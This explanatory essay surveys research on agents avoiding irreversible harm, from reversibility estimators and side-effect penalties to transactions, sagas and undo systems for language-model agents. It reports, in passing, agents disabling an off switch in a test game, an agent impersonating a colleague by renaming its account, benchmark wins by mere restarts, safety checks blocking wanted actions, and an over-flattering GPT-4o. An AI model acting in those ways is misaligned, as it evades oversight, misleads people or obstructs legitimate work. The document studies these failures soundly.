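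The proof works by building a bad environment. Suppose, for example, that the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, with L = 1, a million steps and 1,000 queries. The environment splits the range into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a small risk, and a coin toss decides which is which. The wrong action's risk rises from zero at the edges of a section to 1 in 20,000 at the middle, the steepest rise that local generalization allows, and averages 1 in 40,000.

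The 1,000 queries cover at most a tenth of the 10,000 sections. The agent has to guess on the other 900,000 or so inputs, and about 450,000 of its guesses are wrong. Each wrong guess has a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, so the expected number of catastrophes is about 11, and the agent's chance of avoiding them all is about 1 in 77,000. With a million sections, each wrong guess would carry so little risk that the agent would avoid catastrophe about 88% of the time. The builder of the bad environment therefore chooses more sections than the agent has queries but fewer than it has steps.

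Learning is hopeless in this environment because knowing the right action in one section doesn't help the agent predict the right action in the next. Most real policies have more structure. For example, an agent might know that it should brake when an obstacle is nearer than some distance, but not know the distance. If the mentor brakes at 20 metres, the agent can infer that braking is also right at 10. Learning theorists measure this kind of simplicity with the VC dimension. When there are two actions, this is the size of the largest set of inputs to which the candidate policies can assign actions in every possible combination. For the braking rule it is 1, because no such rule brakes for the farther of two obstacles but not for the nearer.

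The agent's total regret and query rate both fall to zero as T grows if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class with finite VC dimension and the environment does not concentrate its inputs on a few difficult points. If an adversary picks the inputs, the class must be simple by a stricter measure. Local generalization is still necessary, because a finite VC dimension alone doesn't make catastrophe avoidable.

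In 2025 Plaut and colleagues extended the guarantee to agents that must earn reward as well as avoid catastrophe, in environments with infinitely many states and no resets. Two earlier guarantees for agents with outside help covered only finite numbers of states. Regret is now the difference between the mentor's total reward and the agent's when both start in the same state, so an agent that goes to Hell while its mentor goes to Heaven has close to the maximum regret.

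The agent keeps a list of the unfamiliar states that led it to ask the mentor, along with the mentor's action in each. In a new state, a standard learning algorithm proposes an action, and the agent looks for the nearest state on the list in which the mentor took that action. If that state is within a distance ε, the agent carries out the proposal. Otherwise it asks the mentor, does what the mentor does and adds the new state to the list. It also asks at random now and then so that the standard algorithm keeps learning. This limits the damage because the standard algorithm makes few mistakes, and each one happens close to a state where the mentor did the same thing, so it can add only a small risk.

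A single catastrophe can make the agent lose the reward of all the remaining steps, so the total risk has to fall as runs get longer, not just the average risk per step. The agent achieves this by being stricter about what counts as familiar when the run is longer. If one number describes the state, the threshold ε is 0.01 for a run of 10,000 steps and 0.001 for a run of a million.

The guarantee becomes much weaker as states become more complicated. If n numbers describe a state, both the regret and the number of queries grow at most roughly as

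T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

Dividing by T gives a per-step bound of T^(−1/(2n+2)). The table leaves out constants and logarithms, so it shows how the bound scales but does not predict how often a real agent would ask.

| Numbers describing a state (n) | Bound per step after a million steps | How many times longer the run must be to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 16 |
| 2 | 10% | 64 |
| 5 | 32% | 4,096 |
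| 10 | 53% | About 4 million |
| 100 | 93% | About 6 × 10⁶⁰ |

The number of queries needed to cover a space grows exponentially with its dimension. Even a small camera image has thousands of pixels, so an agent that used raw images as states would in effect never become independent. A good encoding could describe the same scene with fewer numbers. Plaut and colleagues expect that giving the agent some data at the start would also help.

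The algorithm's developers say it is not ready for practical use. Part of it is very slow to compute, and the agent must measure distances between states perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. Nobody has one. The guarantee also depends on how good the mentor is, and the mentor has to be available before the agent acts. The nearest practical arrangement is having people approve an AI agent's actions, but they take time to respond and sometimes make mistakes.

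### Learning the way back first

Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, took a different approach, in which the agent learns to undo the task while it learns to do it. They wanted to save labour. A robot that practises a task usually needs a person to put everything back after each attempt, and training stops while it waits. Their method trains a forward policy, which learns the task, and a reset policy, which learns to return to the starting state. It works as follows:

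1. The forward policy proposes an action.
2. The software estimates how well the reset policy would do after that action. If the reset policy earns 1 for getting back and 0 for failing, the estimate is the probability of getting back.
3. If the estimate is below a threshold, the agent doesn't take the action, and the reset policy takes over. This is called an early abort. Otherwise the agent goes ahead and the forward policy proposes its next action.
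4. When the attempt ends, the reset policy tries to return to the start. If it fails a set number of times in a row, a person resets the environment by hand.

Suppose a delivery robot is practising near a staircase, and the threshold for its estimated chance of getting back is 40%. If the estimate is 90% after a step along the corridor and 20% after a step towards the stairs, the robot may take the first step but not the second. As the reset policy improves, the estimates rise and the robot can explore further.

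In a small grid world with squares that the agent could not leave, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without increasing the number of steps the agent needed to solve the task. A threshold of 0 blocks nothing when the estimate is a probability, so this roughly compares having the check with not having it. In a task where a simulated arm pushed a puck, the method eventually earned the same reward as ordinary training and needed half as many manual resets. A simulated "cheetah" running near a cliff needed about a tenth as many resets as in ordinary training and ended with a substantially higher reward, probably because it spent less training time stuck at the bottom.

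The estimates are least reliable where the agent has the least experience, which is also where a wrong estimate is most dangerous. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore trained a group of networks, usually 20, and by default the agent aborted if any network's estimate was below the threshold. With only one network, the agent failed to learn the pushing task and still needed many manual resets.

The method does not solve Heaven or Hell. The paper acknowledges that the agent cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state, or a similar one, and needed a manual reset. The method reduces the number of serious errors where a person can repair them, but does not protect against the first one. It also treats all manual resets as equally bad, whether the robot has broken a wine glass or pushed a block out of reach.

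The check can also block actions that people want. In another grid world, the agent could finish the task at either of two goals, one of which it could never leave. The reset policy kept the agent away from that goal. This made practice easier because the agent could start again without help, but the same check would stop an agent from posting a letter, even if that were its job, because posting can't be undone.

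### Inferring irreversibility from the order of events

Grinsztajn and colleagues estimated reversibility without a reset policy or human labels. They took pairs of observations from an agent's past runs, shuffled each pair and trained a classifier to predict which observation came first. If the classifier can do so with high confidence, the change between them is probably hard to reverse. For example, anyone can tell that a photograph of a whole egg was taken before one of the same egg broken, but not which of two photographs of a lift on different floors was taken first, because the lift can move in either direction.

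For two states s and s′, let ψ(s′, s) be the probability that s comes after s′, in runs that contain both. The estimated reversibility of an action a in state s is the average of ψ(s′, s) over the states s′ that the action may lead to. The main theorem connects it with the chance of actually returning to s under the agent's current policy π:

estimated reversibility ≥ ½ × chance of returning to s after taking a

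The factor of one half appears because an agent that leaves s and later returns has been in s both before and after s′. In a randomly chosen pair, s will then be the later state about half the time. The theorem implies that the real chance of return is at most twice the estimate, so if the estimate is 3%, the agent returns at most 6% of the time. However, a high estimate does not guarantee that the action is reversible.

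The ceiling applies only to the policy that produced the data, and another policy might easily undo the same action. The paper also shows that if the agent takes every available action with probability at least ρ, and some policy is sure to undo an action within K steps, the estimate for that action is at least ρᴷ/2. This bound is of little practical use. With ρ = 10% and K = 5, only an estimate below 0.000005 would prove that no policy is sure to undo the action within five steps, and a trained classifier is unlikely to be that precise.

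An agent's habits can also mislead the classifier. If a robot always cleans the kitchen before the hall, moving from the kitchen to the hall will look irreversible in the data. Grinsztajn and colleagues reduce this problem by using agents whose policies keep changing and include some randomness. An earlier paper, *Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019), proposed a learned quantity that increases when an agent makes a change that is hard to reverse. But the method learned from a randomly acting agent, which may never reach the interesting parts of a difficult task.

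An agent can use the estimates in two ways. Reversibility-Aware Exploration subtracts a penalty from the reward when a change looks too hard to reverse, so the agent may still make the change if the reward is large enough. Reversibility-Aware Control rejects any action whose estimated reversibility is below a threshold and draws another from the policy until one passes. The second method suits tasks in which irreversible actions are never acceptable, but it fails in tasks that require one.

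The first test was Cartpole, in which a program moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The agent learned to balance the pole for the maximum of 200 steps even when the usual reward was removed and only the exploration penalty was left. In a version lasting up to 50,000 steps, the control method filtered randomly chosen actions and, with a suitable threshold, kept the pole up seemingly without limit. Two standard learning algorithms reached at most 1,152 and 2,801 steps. The classifier had learned from random runs that lasted only 20 steps on average. Cartpole is a favorable test for the method, though, because most of the task is avoiding positions from which the pole can't recover.

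Sokoban is a fairer test because some pushes make the puzzle unsolvable. Adding the exploration penalty to an existing learning algorithm improved its performance, and the agent consistently solved all 1,000 test levels. This is probably because it spent less of its early training in unsolvable positions.

In a third environment, called Turf, an agent had to reach a goal without stepping on grass, which would turn it brown permanently. With the control method, the agent learned more slowly but damaged no grass during training. However, the classifier was trained on earlier runs in which an agent moved at random and trampled the grass, so training one the same way for a real lawn would mean damaging a lawn first. The threshold also has to be chosen carefully, because a low one lets irreversible actions through and a high one can stop the agent from learning the task at all.

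### What later methods added

Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, assumed that a learning robot will sometimes get stuck and trained it to detect when it has. When a classifier estimates that the current state has less than a 50% chance of being recoverable, the robot asks a person for a reset. The person also labels which recent states were already unrecoverable. Every state after the first unrecoverable one is also unrecoverable, so the person can find where the change happened by checking the middle state and repeatedly halving the search, which takes about ten checks for a run of 1,000 states.

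In a maze task, the method used 3,260 labels for 200,000 states. In two tasks with simulated objects that the robot could drop out of reach, the agent needed 80 and 124 resets, or about one every 25,000 steps. Leave No Trace and the penalty based on the order of events needed significantly more resets. Unlike the agents with mentors, which ask for help before an error, this agent asks after it, so the method works only when a person can undo what the robot can't, as when someone picks up a dropped object.

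In *Learning to Undo*, Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025) combined a penalty for actions that are hard to reverse with an undo mechanism. Their program estimates reversibility by counting how often the agent returns to a state within a few steps of leaving it, rather than by training a classifier. When the outcome of an action looks much worse than expected, the program returns the agent to its previous state. They tested the parts separately in two standard toy problems, one where the agent walks beside a cliff and one where it drives a taxi and can try to pick up or drop off a passenger in the wrong place.

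| Method | Falls per cliff run | Illegal actions per taxi run |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 2.21 | 110.2 |
| Reversibility penalty only | 2.38 | 111.8 |
| Undo only | 0.004 | 0.03 |
| Full method | 0.004 | 0.07 |

The undo produced the entire 99.8% reduction in falls, while the penalty alone performed slightly worse than ordinary learning. This is a reason for caution about learned reversibility penalties, though the experiments covered only the paper's own simple version on two small grids.

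The agent also appears not to have learned to behave much better. With undo only, it reversed about 110 actions in each taxi run, almost exactly the number of illegal actions the ordinary learner made. It apparently kept trying illegal actions and having them undone. An undo that works every time removes the harm, but it also removes much of the pressure to stop making the error.

Newer planning methods try to predict permanent failures before the agent acts. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) starts with a world model, a network that predicts the result of a series of actions. Such a network usually gives one prediction, close to the average of the possible outcomes. If an agent crossing thin ice either reaches the far side or falls through, the average is something in between that never happens, and a plan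 based on it doesn't account for the fall.

The planner samples several possible futures for each plan and estimates how long the agent would take to reach the goal in each. In one example, the direct path over the ice takes 10 time steps if the ice holds, and a detour takes 20. The agent falls through the ice half the time and stays stuck until the run ends at step 50. The expected time over the ice is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30 steps, so the planner chooses the detour.

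To recognise that a fall is permanent, the planner learns a measure of travel time that can differ by direction. An ordinary distance is the same both ways, so a fall would add only about one step to the estimate. Training pushes up the estimated time between states unless the recorded runs show a faster way. Many runs may show an agent falling in, but none shows one climbing out, so the estimate for climbing out stays high. The measure needs recordings of falls and, like the classifier for the order of events, cannot distinguish impossible moves from those that are merely missing from the recordings.

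Chowdhury and colleagues report the highest average success rate among the methods they compared on nine navigation, reaching and manipulation tasks. But their planner's only penalty for a fall is the time left in the run. In the ice example, the direct path has an expected time of 10 + 40p, where p is the chance of falling, so the planner would cross the ice whenever p was below 25%. Taking that much risk would be reckless for a person or an expensive robot, though it is sensible for a simulated agent that starts afresh in the next run. The planner handles irreversible outcomes better than its predecessors, but its designers still have to decide how heavily to penalize each one.

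### Penalties for side effects

Designers cannot list every kind of damage an agent might do, so researchers have looked for a general penalty on side effects instead of a separate penalty for each kind.

A simple penalty for irreversible side effects applies when the agent can no longer return to the starting state. But once the agent has broken one vase, it can't return anyway, so the penalty gives it no reason to avoid breaking others. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) addresses this with a penalty that depends on how many states the agent has made unreachable, compared with a baseline. For example, a room with three vases, each either whole or broken, has eight possible states. Breaking one vase makes four of them unreachable, and breaking all three makes seven unreachable. The penalty therefore grows with the damage, without the designer having to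 specify that vases matter.

Attainable utility preservation replaces states with goals. The designers choose some auxiliary goals, which may be random, and the penalty measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue them. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of such methods, gives the standard formula:

penalty(s, a) = [|Q₁(s, a) − Q₁(s, ∅)| + … + |Q_N(s, a) − Q_N(s, ∅)|] / [Q₁(s, ∅) + … + Q_N(s, ∅)]

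Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could still collect for auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing for one step. The agent maximizes its ordinary reward minus λ times the penalty, where the designers choose the weight λ.

Suppose a robot can either push a crate into a corner, where it will stay, or walk around it. Pushing earns 5 points, walking around earns 4 and doing nothing earns 0. There are two auxiliary goals, each worth 10 after doing nothing.

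| Action | Reward | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Penalty | Score with λ = 1 | λ = 10 | λ = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the crate | 5 | 4 | 10 | 0.3 | 4.7 | 2 | −55 |
| Walk around it | 4 | 9.5 | 10 | 0.025 | 3.975 | 3.75 | −1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the penalty weight λ set to 1, the robot pushes the crate. At 10 it walks around the crate, and at 200 it does nothing. Any useful action changes something, so a large enough weight always leads to inaction. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) point out that the original method has no principled way to choose λ. They adapt the penalty to language-model agents by raising λ after each bad outcome and lowering it after good ones. This can hold the long-run rate of bad outcomes to a target, but λ rises only after a bad outcome has happened, which is too late when the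 error is irreparable.

The choice of baseline causes other failures. If the penalty compares the world with its starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent any change, including changes people make. An agent in a canteen kitchen could reduce its penalty by stopping people from eating the food, because eating it is irreversible, even though the canteen exists to feed them. Comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had never acted avoids this problem but creates another. Suppose an agent earns its reward by rescuing a vase that is about to fall off a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the agent can collect the reward and then smash the vase to return to the baseline. Comparing each action only with doing nothing at that step removes this incentive, because once the agent has rescued the vase, the baseline includes the intact vase.

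*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) tested these variants in five small games. An ordinary learner pushed a crate into a corner, bumped into a person and disabled its off switch. It passed the other two games because without a penalty it had no motive to interfere or to cancel its own good work. A penalty based on the starting state led the agent to interfere, and one based on a world in which the agent never acted led it to cancel its own work. Relative reachability passed three games but failed the cancelling and off-switch games. Attainable utility with the step-by-step baseline passed all five.

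The formula counts gains as well as losses because a penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage an agent from avoiding shutdown, which preserves its ability to pursue other goals. A version of attainable utility that counted only losses also failed the off-switch game.

Five small games are weak evidence for a general method, especially when the winning method's proponents ran the comparison. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) later tested the method in larger simulated worlds. They were surprised to find that a single randomly generated auxiliary goal was enough for the agent to finish its task and avoid many side effects, with modest overhead.

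Better baselines don't help when the task itself requires an irreversible change. A penalty of this kind treats shredding expired records on request much like shredding current ones by mistake. Designers can exempt the requested shredding, but then they have to list which effects matter, as they did before they had a general penalty.

### Trials outside simulation

All of these experiments took place in simulators, games or benchmarks. The work on asking a mentor contains proofs but no experiments. Xie and colleagues left tests on real robots to later work. So did Eysenbach and colleagues, although they designed their method to spare people from resetting real robots.

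One obstacle is that a simulator gives the software information that the real world does not. In simulation, a program can compare the current state exactly with the starting state, but a robot has to infer from noisy sensors whether everything is back in place. If its camera can't distinguish a cracked glass from a whole one, it will record a successful reset even after cracking the glass. Chowdhury and colleagues likewise used the simulator's record of the agent's position to find the rare moments when chance could decide the outcome, such as at the edge of the ice. They drew half of their sampler's training sequences from those moments.

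The undo that worked so well in the cliff and taxi problems relies even more on the simulator because, as Sorstkins and colleagues note, it requires a way to restore the previous state at any moment. On a grid, that means changing the agent's recorded position back, but engineers have to build a way to restore files, databases and bank accounts.

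## Undo: checkpoints, rollback and compensating actions

Database engineers needed a reliable way to undo changes long before AI agents existed, because a bank's computer can crash halfway through moving money between accounts. Their solution was the transaction, a group of changes that a database makes either completely or not at all. Developers have since adapted transactions for agents and run into the same limit that banks did earlier. Rolling back a transaction restores the database's records but can't recover cash that an ATM has already paid out.

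### Transactions

To transfer £100, a database has to subtract the money from one account and add it to another. If the computer crashes between the two changes, £100 disappears. Many databases therefore write the old balances to a log before changing them. When the computer restarts, the database finds the unfinished transaction in the log and puts the old balances back. Returning to a saved earlier state like this is called a rollback, and the saved state is called a checkpoint. If both changes go through, the database commits the transaction, which makes them permanent.

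Jim Gray's *The Transaction Concept* (1981) traces the idea of a transaction to contract law, where people may negotiate for weeks but a signature binds them all at once. Gray gave transactions three properties: they obey the system's rules (consistency), take effect entirely or not at all (atomicity), and survive later failures once committed (durability). He expected undo to remain necessary even on a perfect machine, where he wrote that at least one transaction in 100 would still fail because someone entered the wrong data or lacked authorization.

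Because committed transactions are durable, nobody can roll them back. In Gray's example, a firm that has underpaid someone has to make a further payment. He called such corrections compensating transactions and compared them to bookkeeping, where accountants never alter the books but add a new entry to correct an error. By the time anyone notices an error, other transactions may have relied on the wrong figure, for instance to calculate tax or approve a loan. Davies and Bjork had earlier proposed a ledger that recorded these dependencies, so that a correction could reach every later transaction that used the wrong figure. Gray reported that this record would grow exponentially.

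Some actions cannot be rolled back even before the transaction commits. Gray called an action "real" if it cannot be undone once done, and gave examples involving cash dispensers and airplane wings. Since an aborted transaction must leave no visible effect, the system has to delay real actions until the transaction is certain to commit. For example, a bank can credit the account if a cash machine records a withdrawal and then jams, but it can't get the notes back if the machine releases them first and a crash then erases the record.

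### Sagas

A database usually locks the records a transaction uses until the transaction commits, so that nobody acts on half-finished changes. This causes little trouble when the transaction takes milliseconds, but one that lasts for hours keeps anyone else who needs those records waiting. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting such a transaction into a sequence of short ones, called a saga. Each step commits as soon as it finishes, and each has a compensating action that can amend its effects. If the saga can't continue, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order.

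The same arrangement suits an agent that books a trip, because airlines and hotels won't lock their records while it deals with the other companies. Suppose the agent books a flight, a hotel, an airport transfer, a rental car and a concert ticket, and the traveller then falls ill. The agent cancels the concert first and the flight last, since later bookings may depend on earlier ones, as the transfer depends on the flight's arrival time. If each cancellation succeeds 98% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all five succeed is

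0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904, or about 90%

About one cancelled trip in ten therefore leaves the traveller with a booking they no longer want. At the same rate, the chance of a complete undo is 82% for 10 steps, 67% for 20 and 36% for 50.

Compensation is still far better than nothing. Suppose that each booking fails 5% of the time and that the agent gives up on the trip at the first failure. Compensating actions would then cut the share of all trips that end half-booked from 17.6% to 0.8%. Retrying each failed cancellation once would raise the success rate of the five-step undo from 90% to 99.8%, provided the failures were temporary faults such as a lost connection. A retry doesn't help if the hotel's cancellation deadline has passed.

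Sagas also give up some of the protection that locks provide. Other people can see each step as soon as it commits, so a hotel may turn someone away while the agent holds the last room, and cancelling the room an hour later doesn't bring that guest back. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (1990) treats compensation as a range, from ordinary undo to special-purpose repairs for a particular application. Cancelling the room is close to ordinary undo, but somebody would have to design a special-purpose repair, such as finding the other guest somewhere to stay.

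### Rewind, repair, replay

In 2003 Aaron Brown and David Patterson built an undo for the people who run computer systems and tested it on an email server. The operator rewinds the whole server to a point before the error, repairs the cause, and then has the software replay everything users have done since that point.

Suppose that on Monday an operator installs a faulty spam filter that deletes genuine messages, and nobody notices until Wednesday. Restoring Monday's backup would remove the filter but lose two days of everyone's mail. With replay, the software delivers those two days of mail again through a working filter, which leaves the system close to how it would have been without the error.

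However, the users have already lived through the original two days. If the repaired filter removes a message that someone has answered, the reply now refers to a message that isn't there. The software can't change what users remember, so Brown and Patterson had it explain such changes to them, which is a form of compensation.

### An undo agent for cloud services

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) cites Brown and Patterson's work as the source of its undo mechanism. The system is a group of language-model agents that repairs faults in cloud services, the remotely hosted software behind most websites. One agent detects a fault, another diagnoses it, and a third attempts a repair of up to 20 commands. If the repair makes things worse, an undo agent reverses it.

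To decide what counts as worse, the software calculates the severity of the system's condition before and after the repair:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service guarantees + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The designers choose the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, and severity is infinite if the whole system is down. The repair stands if severity is no higher than before.

If each alert adds 1, each broken guarantee adds 3 and each unhealthy machine adds 5 (these weights are invented), a fault with four alerts, one broken guarantee and one unhealthy machine has a severity of 4 + 3 + 5 = 12. In one of the paper's examples, severity starts at 12, rises to 18 while the agent moves work off a machine, and then falls to 9, so the repair stands. In another, the agent installs a bad version of a program, which raises severity from 15 to 30, and the undo agent brings it back to 15.

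Chen and colleagues call this rule transactional no-regression and prove that severity after any number of attempts never exceeds its starting value. This holds because reading data changes nothing, a repair that is kept has not raised the severity, and an undone repair leaves the system as it was.

The proof assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time and that the undo restores the earlier state exactly. The second assumption is hard to meet. If each command's undo worked 98% of the time, as in the travel example, STRATUS could fully reverse a 20-command repair only 67% of the time. To reach 98% for the whole repair, each undo would have to work 99.9% of the time.

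STRATUS makes the assumption more realistic by restricting what the agents may do. It refuses any command that has no matching undo, and it moves files to a backup volume instead of deleting them. It also keeps a list of changes and reverses them from latest to earliest. Cloud platforms such as Kubernetes make reversal easier because they work from a written description of the system's intended state. When the undo agent restores the old description, the platform changes the running programs to match. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult for data inside applications and for interactions with outside systems.

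The guarantee covers only the states that other agents see between repairs. Customers who use the service during a failed repair still get the system with a severity of 30. The guarantee is also limited to what the formula counts, so a repair that silenced every alert by switching off a feature that customers rely on could pass.

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. It solved nine of 13 repair problems from the AIOpsLab benchmark, while the best competing agent solved six. On the ITBench benchmark, it solved nine of 18 problems, or 50%, while that benchmark's own agent had a success rate of 9.2%. The ITBench result is weaker than it looks, because in eight problems STRATUS succeeded by restarting the failed parts one after another. Restarting cleared the faults the benchmark had injected, but it usually wouldn't fix a wrong setting in a real system.

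The most informative test removed the undo.

| Version of STRATUS | AIOpsLab problems solved | Success rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 15.4% | 73 seconds |
| Retries without undo | 3 of 13 | 23.1% | 1,222 seconds |
| Retries with undo | 9 of 13 | 69.2% | 812 seconds |

Retrying without undo solved only one more problem than a single attempt, and took longer than the full system. Chen and colleagues explain that failed repairs tend to damage the system further, so each new attempt starts from a worse state. The test was small, with thirteen problems, and measured successful repairs rather than harm prevented. Even so, a difference of six problems suggests undo can make an agent more capable as well as safer.

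### Restoring the agent and its files together

Undoing the work of an agent that edits files means restoring both the files and the agent's context. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that saves both each time the model makes a decision. When the agent concludes that it is stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what it has learned, such as which approach failed. The software restores both to that checkpoint and adds the note to the context, and the agent continues.

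In one task, an agent had to repair a software library and generate a catalogue while leaving six deliberately malformed test files unchanged. It ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the six files with valid ones. An agent without rewind made new malformed files, but their contents didn't match the originals, and it met nine of the ten requirements. An agent that restarted from the beginning after each failure recovered the files every time but lost its repairs, and it met eight requirements after 26 restarts. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to just before it ran the program, kept its repairs, used the right setting and met all ten.

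Zhuang and colleagues measured the effect on 82 long engineering tasks, using GPT-5.4. After each submission, a checking program reported the first unmet requirement to the agent. The researchers also removed the parts of AgentRewind one at a time.

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewind | 62.2% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Context restored, but not files | 43.9% |
| Files restored, but not context | 65.9% |
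| Both restored, but no note | 51.2% |

Restoring the context without the files was much worse than not rewinding. The agent's context then describes the files as they were, but the files still contain changes the agent no longer has a record of. Leaving out the note was also worse than not rewinding, probably because nothing stopped the agent from repeating its error.

The benefit was smaller on an existing benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the success rate rose from 78.7% to 83.1%. The 82 tasks came from a benchmark that the researchers had built themselves. On that benchmark the advantage was modest for short tasks and larger for longer ones, so task length may explain part of the difference. Zhuang and colleagues also took 50 runs in which an agent had failed and continued each one both with and without rewind. With AgentRewind, 15 of them succeeded, considerably more than the four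 that succeeded without it, but most still failed.

AgentRewind restores only the files in the agent's workspace and cannot undo network requests or calls to outside services. When it rewinds, it copies the steps before the checkpoint from a log instead of running them again, so it doesn't repeat their outside effects. But the agent may repeat the outside effects of steps after the checkpoint unless its note mentions them.

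### How a restored agent pays twice

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can cost money. A user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. The agent makes up a reference number, and the bank completes the transfer. The agent then crashes while requesting a receipt, so its software restores it to a checkpoint from before the transfer. The restored agent's context has no record of the transfer, so it sends $500 again with a new reference number, and the bank treats this as a separate payment.

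As a standard protection against double payment, banks and payment companies ask the sender for a unique key with each request. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the earlier result and doesn't pay again. This works for ordinary programs because they send the same request when they retry, but a language model writes its request anew each time. Small rounding differences in the hardware can change the text even on the setting meant to make the model's output repeatable.

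Zheng and colleagues tested this with a simulated bank that checked for repeated reference numbers. A duplicate payment occurred in all ten runs with a restore and in none of the ten without one. Ten runs with a single model can't show how often this happens in practice, but Zheng and colleagues also found reports of repeated or leftover tool effects in all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed, including emails sent twice and customers charged twice. None of the frameworks guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once.

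Ordinary software can create the key instead of the model, but it then has to decide which requests are the same. If it creates a new key for every call, the restored agent's payment gets a new key and goes through. If it derives the key from the recipient and the amount, it will block a second $500 payment that Bob is owed. A key based on an invoice number avoids both errors, since nobody should pay the same invoice twice. This works only if each action has such a number, the agent supplies the right one, and the bank keeps old keys long enough.

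Zheng and colleagues propose an effect log, which records every irreversible tool call and its result. After a restore, a small language model compares each new call with the log. If the call means the same as an earlier one, even with a different reference number, the software returns the recorded result instead of repeating the call. If the recipient or the amount has changed, the software blocks the call until someone confirms that the agent is starting a new course of action. The researchers have not yet built this system, and they note that the comparing model could make mistakes.

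An effect log also has to be stored outside the checkpoint, or the restore will erase it along with the agent's memory. Every outward call has to pass through the log. If the computer crashes after the bank has paid but before the software has written the entry, the log will wrongly show no payment. The software can write "about to pay" beforehand, but after a crash somebody still has to ask the bank whether the payment went through.

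An outbox avoids some of these problems by delaying external effects. The agent puts a message or payment in a queue, and separate software sends it only after a check has passed and the agent will no longer roll back past that point. This applies Gray's rule for the cash machine to agents. If an agent queues 40 emails and a reviewer finds the wrong price in them, the software can delete all 40.

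The arrangement works only if the action can wait and the agent can continue without a reply. Emails to customers usually meet both conditions. A hotel booking often doesn't, because the agent needs the confirmation before it can book the transfer. An outbox doesn't help with errors that people discover after the message is sent. Its sending program can also crash between sending a message and marking it as sent, so the outbox still needs unique keys.

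Restoring an earlier state can also bring back permissions that have already been used. Zheng and colleagues cite a fault report for Vault, a program that stores passwords and access tokens, in which a single-use token reappeared after someone restored the database from a snapshot. An agent restored to a point just after a manager's approval may likewise regain an approval it has already used. The service that accepts approvals therefore needs its own record of which ones agents have used.

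### Whether an agent should run its own repair

Few researchers work on these undo mechanisms. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and 200 with writing it. Only 27, about 6%, offered any form of rollback, the rarest of the ten capabilities the survey covered. The 27 include systems that only restore the agent's own memory or reverse a half-finished task. Rollback of outside effects, such as a payment, was "rarer still".

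The survey maps one research area and is not a complete count. Interest in rollback is growing, as none of the surveyed works from before 2025 included it, compared with 9.5% of those from 2026. But Ding and colleagues found no work that reported how often systems recovered from errors in stored information, or what resources recovery required. AgentRewind, which appeared two months after the survey, does report success rates, though only for files and context.

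When an agent has an undo, someone has to decide when to use it and how far back to go. The agent knows the task best, but it may also have misunderstood the situation. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was. It opened the chat program's administration page and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to somebody else and waited 81 turns for a reply. Two of its observations showed the mistake, but it acted on neither. An agent that believes everything is in order has no reason to start a repair.

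Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems. The typical error entered about a fifth of the way through the run, long before the failure became visible. In 72% of the runs, information such as a search result or another agent's message contradicted the error before the failure. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. Agents or tools flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error.

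Undo would often have been the wrong remedy anyway. Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. This fits the AgentRewind result, in which restoring everything without the note did more harm than good.

These figures have two weaknesses. An AI model, Claude, annotated the runs, although the researchers compared its results with human labels where they existed. The sample also contained only failed runs, so the study can't establish how often agents notice and repair their own mistakes. It shows only that the agents that failed had usually missed evidence they could have used.

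STRATUS and AgentRewind suggest a division of labour. In both, the agent does work that requires judgement, such as planning a new repair or choosing a checkpoint, but it relies on external signals rather than its own account of events to learn that something is wrong. In STRATUS these are alerts and failed user requests, and in AgentRewind they come from the checking program. The undo itself is mechanical. Chen and colleagues describe their undo agent as "arguably not intelligent", since it just works backwards through a list of changes. This seems sensible for an agent that may have lost track of the true state, because the recorded list doesn't depend on what the agent believes.

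The division works less well for compensating actions, which often require judgement. An agent can't work out from a list how to apologise to a customer or whether to offer a refund. If the agent's own misunderstanding caused the problem, a person or a separate agent that starts from the outside records is a better choice than the original agent.

### Returning to an earlier model

Sometimes the fault is in the model itself rather than in an agent's actions. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it excessively flattering and agreeable. Three days later the company began returning users to the previous version, and the rollback took about a day. OpenAI could do this because it had kept the old weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and it controls the computers that run ChatGPT.

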